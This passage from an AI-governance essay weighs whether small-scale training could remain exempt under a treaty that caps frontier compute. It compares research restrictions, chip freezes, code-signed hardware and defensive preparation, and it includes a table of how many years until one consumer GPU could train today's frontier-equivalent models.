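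*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) leans towards secrecy. It argues that compute thresholds become less effective as models become smaller, more widely available and easier to train on scattered machines, so governments should pay more attention to algorithms, data and information security. Keeping an efficient method inside a few well-guarded companies would delay its spread without forbidding the research. But somebody else is more likely to find the same method as more people work on the problem.

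Restricting research is the only one of these measures that slows algorithmic progress. It also limits what people may study and publish. It is harder to verify than a ban on large clusters because a useful experiment may need only a few chips.

### Slowing down consumer chips

Governments could also try to slow the fall in training costs by stopping gaming cards from getting faster, but most of that fall comes from better algorithms. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip speed per dollar improves by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, so together with sixfold annual progress in algorithms, this cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 29,000 in five years. If chips stopped improving altogether, the factor would still be about 7,800.

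A freeze would bring only this small benefit, and gamers, film studios and scientists would have to do without better cards. It makes more sense if research restrictions have already worked, because faster chips would then be the main remaining source of danger. Even then it wouldn't be urgent, because a thousandfold improvement takes 26 years at a rate of 1.3 times a year.

### Computers that run only approved programs

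A longer-term idea is to build computers that keep their owners' data private but block the training of dangerous models. One version relies on code signing. The maker stores a public key in each chip, a reviewer signs every program that passes inspection, and the chip checks the signature before running the program. No one needs to learn what the owner does with the program.

In an online discussion, supporters point out that iPhones and games consoles already work this way and that most people don't mind. Critics reply that buyers chose those devices, and that anyone who dislikes the restrictions can still get an unrestricted computer. A law covering every fast chip would take away that alternative.

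Code signing also works poorly for AI programming tools. A reviewer can inspect a finished game once, but the same signed programming tool can train a harmless model or a forbidden one. The chip would therefore need a further rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and a way to recognise when separate runs belong together. Like other limits built into chips, code signing would take years to develop and would apply only to new cards, so it is not a solution for the next five years. If a treaty did stop the frontier from advancing for decades, there would be time to solve the technical problems and replace the old cards.

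### Accepting the risk and preparing for it

The remaining option is to accept that small-scale training will eventually produce dangerous models and to use the time before then to make the world harder to attack, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers find them and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Because new capabilities appear first in the largest models, thresholds that follow the frontier give defenders time to prepare. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP at first would come within reach of a two-year run on 16 H100s after about two and a half years at the sixfold rate, or four years at the threefold rate.

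That head start exists only if nobody publishes the weights. Open-weight models are currently about three months behind the frontier, so defenders have only months before anyone with suitable hardware can use a new ability. Defences are therefore worth building whatever happens to the exemption.

Scher and colleagues think relying on defences is good enough against the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which humanity could probably survive. They worry most about a superintelligence with goals of its own. They don't think humanity could recover from that, so they see no substitute for preventing its creation. Someone who doubts that small clusters could ever produce a superintelligence will find it much easier to rely on defences.

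### Would a pause leave years or decades?

Some people argue that a ban can't last because training needs less and less compute. They expect dangerous training to fit on a personal computer eventually. Governments would then have to either monitor everyone's machines, which these critics consider unacceptable, or give up control. The critics would rather not build a regime that leads to that choice.

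Others reply that the fall isn't inevitable. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt could last for decades, and one participant in the same online discussion thinks a society determined to stop could have a century or more. If governments saw that home computers would soon be able to train dangerous AI, they could stop the research, stop making faster chips, and use the remaining time to develop private but verifiable hardware.

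The disagreement is largely about how fast algorithms would improve while a treaty was in force. The table below shows how long it would be before one RTX 5090, running for 100 days at 40% of its theoretical speed, had enough compute to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP today.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Model that takes 10^24 FLOP today | Model that takes 10^26 FLOP today |
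|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 years | 7 years |
| 3 | 7 years | 11 years |
| 1.5 | 18 years | 29 years |
| 1.2 | 40 years | 65 years |

These times may be too short, because a card with 32 GB of memory can train a model of only about two billion parameters, and nobody knows whether a model that small could ever match today's frontier models. But they also ignore anyone with more than one card. With those reservations, the pessimists are right if research continues at close to its present speed. For the exemption to stay safe for decades, a treaty would have to reduce the yearly improvement in training efficiency to about 1.5 times or less.

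Whether it could do that is hard to say. The optimist in the discussion is about 85% confident that stopping large-scale industrial investment would be enough, because independent researchers would make little progress alone. He or she also expects social stigma to keep most people away from the field. Critics answer that many useful experiments need little compute, so governments would have to suppress publications as well. They add that far more people would want to work on AI in their spare time than on nuclear weapons.

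The nuclear comparison partly supports both sides. After decades of control, there is still no known way to enrich uranium cheaply in a basement. Yet physicists have studied enrichment with lasers since the 1970s, and basic research on it has remained legal, so the absence of a cheap method may owe more to physics than to the rules. Most research on AI algorithms now happens in companies with enormous budgets, and a treaty could end those budgets much more easily than it could stop individuals from thinking about the problem. Such a treaty would probably slow progress a good deal, but no government has yet tried to restrict research on AI algorithms on this scale, so there is no evidence that the rate would fall as far as 1.5.
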